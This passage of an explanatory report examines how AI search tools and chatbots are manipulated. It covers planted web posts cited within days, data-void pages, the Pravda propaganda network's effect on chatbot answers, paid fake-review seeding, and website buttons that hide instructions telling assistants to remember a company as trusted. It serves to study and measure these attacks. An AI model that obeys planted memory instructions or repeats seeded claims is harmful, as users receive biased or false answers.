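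In May 2026, Google reworded its spam policies to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* links the change to the BBC's investigation. Google described the change as a clarification of rules it already enforced.

Germain's test involved one joke and a few systems. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on ten AI search platforms. Four serve mainly the English-language web (ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity and Grok), and six are Chinese, including DeepSeek, Doubao and Kimi. The researchers invented a concept that was new to the web and posted about it on public websites from ordinary accounts. Eight of the ten platforms cited the posts within seven days. The posts contained distinctive names, phrases and figures, so the researchers could tell when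 an answer used their content as well as linking to them. In the most successful case, these markers appeared in 65.7% of later answers.

All four English-language tools cited the invented concept, but Southern (2026) notes in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that posts on the other topics mostly failed. Liu and colleagues don't claim they could reliably manipulate arbitrary answers. They reported the weaknesses to the companies concerned.

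Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, studied data voids, which are topics with little or no reliable coverage. They published one page for each of 56 such topics and put related questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Their pages appeared in 31% of responses. Sceptical wording reduced this share only slightly, and the choice of model made no large difference.

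This 31% is not comparable with a laboratory attack success rate, because it includes responses that used the page but warned about it, and a few that only listed the link. The page's content appeared in 29.6% of responses, and 26.8% of those carried a warning, so roughly 22% of all responses passed on the content without one. The study also assumes that something has already led the user to ask about the attacker's topic, which may be the harder part of a real campaign.

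### Russian propaganda in chatbot answers

The best-known real campaign is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Some of the sites have very few human readers, and researchers suspect that AI systems are the intended audience. The campaign presumably aims to shift opinion about Russia and its war in Ukraine, but most audits have tested whether chatbots repeat particular false claims, not whether they express biased opinions.

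The first prominent audit came from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports that ten chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Claude and Grok, repeated false narratives from the network 33% of the time. According to infoDOCKET (2025), the chatbots debunked the narratives in 48% of answers and gave no answer in 18%. The audit used 15 narratives. If NewsGuard asked each chatbot about each narrative in its usual three styles (innocent, leading and malicious), there were 450 answers, 151 of which repeated a false narrative.

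A month later, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported a very different result. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, repeating each from two countries and in several separate sessions. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), nearly all from Copilot, but only four of these used the link to support a false claim.

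Later audits tested newer systems and chose their questions in different ways:

- NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with NewsGuard of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. It used 30 questions about recent false claims from Russia, China and Iran.
- The British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers about claims from a Russian organisation under EU sanctions, as InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports.
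- Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) covers Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, with questions about claims that had little or no mainstream coverage.
- Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, describe the largest audit, with 6,000 questions generated from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine. Five models gave nearly 90,000 answers.

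| Audit | Tested or published | Systems | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sadeghi and Blachez | March 2025 | 10 | 33% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | April 2025 | 4 | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos, reported by InternetUA | July 2026 | 5 | About 17% supported the claim |
| NPR | July 2026 | 6 | About 25% failed to debunk the claim fully |
| Global Disinformation Index | October 2026 | 2 | 70% (Claude) and 71% (Mistral) repeated the claim |
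| Greene and Shapiro | December 2026 | 5 | Under 10% matched Kremlin narratives |

The 70% figures look alarming partly because they include answers that repeated a false claim without presenting it as true. One question asked whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. Mistral replied that it had. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. Both answers counted as repetition. Counting only answers that presented the claim as true gives about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral. The questions were chosen because good sources were missing.

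NPR's test, unusually, compared chatbots with ordinary search. The chatbots left a false narrative completely unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. AI summaries above search results did worse than either, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk the claim most of the time. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers still gave useful context. After NPR shared the failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them, but that doesn't show how it would handle new false stories.

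### Deliberate seeding or a shortage of sources?

Alyukov and colleagues attribute part of the gap between 33% and 5% to NewsGuard's methods. They object that NewsGuard didn't publish its full questions or coding rules, used obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and counted some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation. In its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard defends the leading and malicious questions by saying that some real users ask them. It also says that replications get different results because chatbots change and reliable reporting appears after a false story spreads, whereas its own audits test claims in the month they spread.

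The timing argument doesn't fit the Pravda audit well. According to The Decoder, the audit's 15 stories were dated between April 2022 and February 2025, so reliable reporting had had years to catch up with some of them. The choice of questions and the coding rules are more likely explanations for most of the gap.

The two sides also disagree about the cause. NewsGuard attributes the false answers to "LLM grooming", the deliberate flooding of the web with material for AI systems to absorb. Alyukov and colleagues attribute them to data voids. They asked three questions about widely debunked claims and ten about narrower ones, five of them taken from NewsGuard. Pravda links appeared in 34 of the 320 answers to the narrow questions and in none of the 96 answers to the others. They argue that if grooming worked, the links should have appeared across all kinds of question.

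This is good evidence about when chatbots retrieve the sites, but weaker evidence about intent. Chatbots would also be most likely to retrieve a page written to influence them where it had no competition, so a data void can explain why a retriever selects a page that someone planted deliberately. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create voids artificially, and Guerra and colleagues later exploited voids on purpose. Lawfare likewise argues that some false answers come from stories that have spread widely through other sites, and others from direct attempts to corrupt AI systems.

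Greene and Shapiro have the best evidence on how often this reaches ordinary users, because they asked far more questions and included ordinary ones about Ukraine, for which the rate was even lower. More than half of the answers that gave the Kremlin's perspective also cast doubt on it. No model was best on every measure. Gemini didn't cite Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with them. But the average rate can be low even if models fail often on a few obscure topics, as the Global Disinformation Index found they did.

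None of these audits can measure how much the propaganda changed the answers, because nobody has a copy of the web without it. The closest substitute is to remove the sites from search results. When the Global Disinformation Index gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers whose search results included those sites fell from 30 of 34 to 1. The number of answers that agreed with the claim was about the same with and without the list (10 and 13 of 34), though the sample was too small to rule out a difference. Other sites may have carried the same claims.

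### Companies that want to be recommended

Covertly pushing an AI system's answer towards one brand is a commercial form of opinion bias when the question, such as which blood-pressure monitor to buy, has no single right answer. Marketers call the wider practice of making clients more visible in AI answers "generative engine optimisation". Much of it is ordinary publicity, but some relies on fabrication.

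In March 2026, an exposé in China revealed that AI platforms had recommended a smart wristband that didn't exist. Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) describes a business that supplied AI systems with invented reviews and experts. The newspaper found in June that this trade had continued under more respectable names, and that the exposé had made it better known. Providers typically demonstrate their results by asking an AI system the same question before and after a campaign, which is weak proof because answers vary between attempts.

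Liu and colleagues bought such a service for $14 to see whether it worked. The vendor published 13 posts about an invented research topic, and one AI search platform cited one of them within an hour. Its answer contained markers that no earlier answer on the topic had included. This was a single purchase, and the topic had no competition, so the result doesn't show how often the service would succeed for a real product.

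Open self-promotion can have a similar effect. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, it cited a company blog that ranked that company first. Readers of the blog would see who wrote it, but people who read only the chatbot's answer might not. This is hard to call an attack, since the company published under its own name.

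### Search, training data and stored memory

Most of these cases involve live retrieval. Germain's claim appeared within a day and the purchased posts within an hour, too soon for a company to have trained a new model on them and released it. Links to the planted pages are further evidence of retrieval. NPR also found more state-aligned sources in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones, although difficult questions may have had fewer good sources.

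Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the rate of false information in NewsGuard's audits doubled in a year. Over the same period, chatbots gained web access and began to refuse fewer questions. Either change could have raised the rate, so the cause of the increase is unclear.

The evidence for influence through training data is indirect. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government when asked in Chinese than in English. The study found a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom, and the researchers attribute it to government control of the media. This suggests that state media can influence a model through its training, but not that the Pravda network has done so. Some developers now take precautions. For example, *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose makers removed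 the network's sites from its training data.

Some companies have instead targeted the memory in which an AI assistant stores information about its user. Microsoft (2026) found "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites that contained hidden instructions to remember a company as a trusted source or recommend it first. It identified over 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, counting attempts whether or not they changed any recommendations. A successful attempt could bias only that user's later answers, so an audit from a fresh account would miss it.

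### Has anyone induced hallucinations on purpose?

The nearest case comes from activists who oppose the collection of online text for AI. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes r/poison, a Reddit group founded in January 2026, with 46,000 followers. It reports that such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI summary to say that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The activists' general aim resembles inducing hallucinations, since they want AI systems to be unreliable and don't much care which errors result. But they supplied the rabies claim themselves, so a system that repeated it would be faithful to its source rather than hallucinating.

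Hu and colleagues suggested that website owners who object to copying may have a similar motive. Some owners send unauthorised crawlers to pages of machine-generated text, mainly to waste the crawlers' time or spoil training data. There seems to be no documented case of this causing a public RAG system to give a user content that was in none of the pages it retrieved.

Public systems can also invent facts without an attacker. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) reports that Perplexity and the Arc search engine confidently described a made-up theory, with graphs and false references. Anyone who suspected an attack would therefore have to show that the system answered correctly before the suspected text appeared.

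### How the open web differs from a laboratory corpus

A researcher who builds a corpus can put a planted passage straight into the index. On the open web, a search service has to find and index the page first, so the product rule for a single passage needs a third factor:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{indexed})\times P(\text{retrieved}\mid\text{indexed})\times P(\text{answer changes}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

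Most laboratory studies set the first factor to 1. They also usually rank passages by text alone, while a web search service may consider the site's reputation. In the tests by Guerra and colleagues, pages on sites with medium or high visibility appeared in 42.3% of responses, compared with 31% overall. If the three visibility levels had similar numbers of responses, pages on the least visible sites appeared in only about 8%. Liu and colleagues found that even 40 posts on a site they hosted themselves received no citations within a week.

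A working journalist's website probably has a longer history and more links from other sites than one set up for an experiment, which may explain why Germain succeeded with his own.

Ranking whole domains by reputation protects search services less well when outsiders can post on reputable sites. Liu and colleagues collected 17,211 citations and found that each platform's 20 most-cited domains supplied between 20.5% and 70.8% of its citations. They also examined 22 publishing platforms associated with frequently cited domains, and 15 had low or medium barriers to opening an account and posting.

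An attack's success also depends on competing pages. Most of the successful live tests used invented concepts or thinly covered topics, whereas the questions in laboratory datasets such as Natural Questions have known answers that some passages in the corpus support. The documents that Choi and colleagues planted reached ChatGPT and Perplexity far more often for invented people than for rare species. A high success rate on topics with little or no coverage is therefore weak evidence of the risk for well-covered ones.

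Public chatbots also have more freedom in how they answer. Laboratory generators often have instructions to answer only from the retrieved passages, whereas a public chatbot may use its training, search again or warn that a claim comes from state media. These behaviors probably explain some of the low rates in the propaganda audits, but they are inconsistent. When the Global Disinformation Index asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, Mistral gave a different answer each time, ranging from denying the claim to stating it as fact.

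Companies change their products quickly, sometimes in response to a published test, so these results apply to the systems as they were when tested. A fix may also be narrow. According to The Decoder, Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly in March 2025 but began using the network's posts on the Russian social media platform VK as sources.
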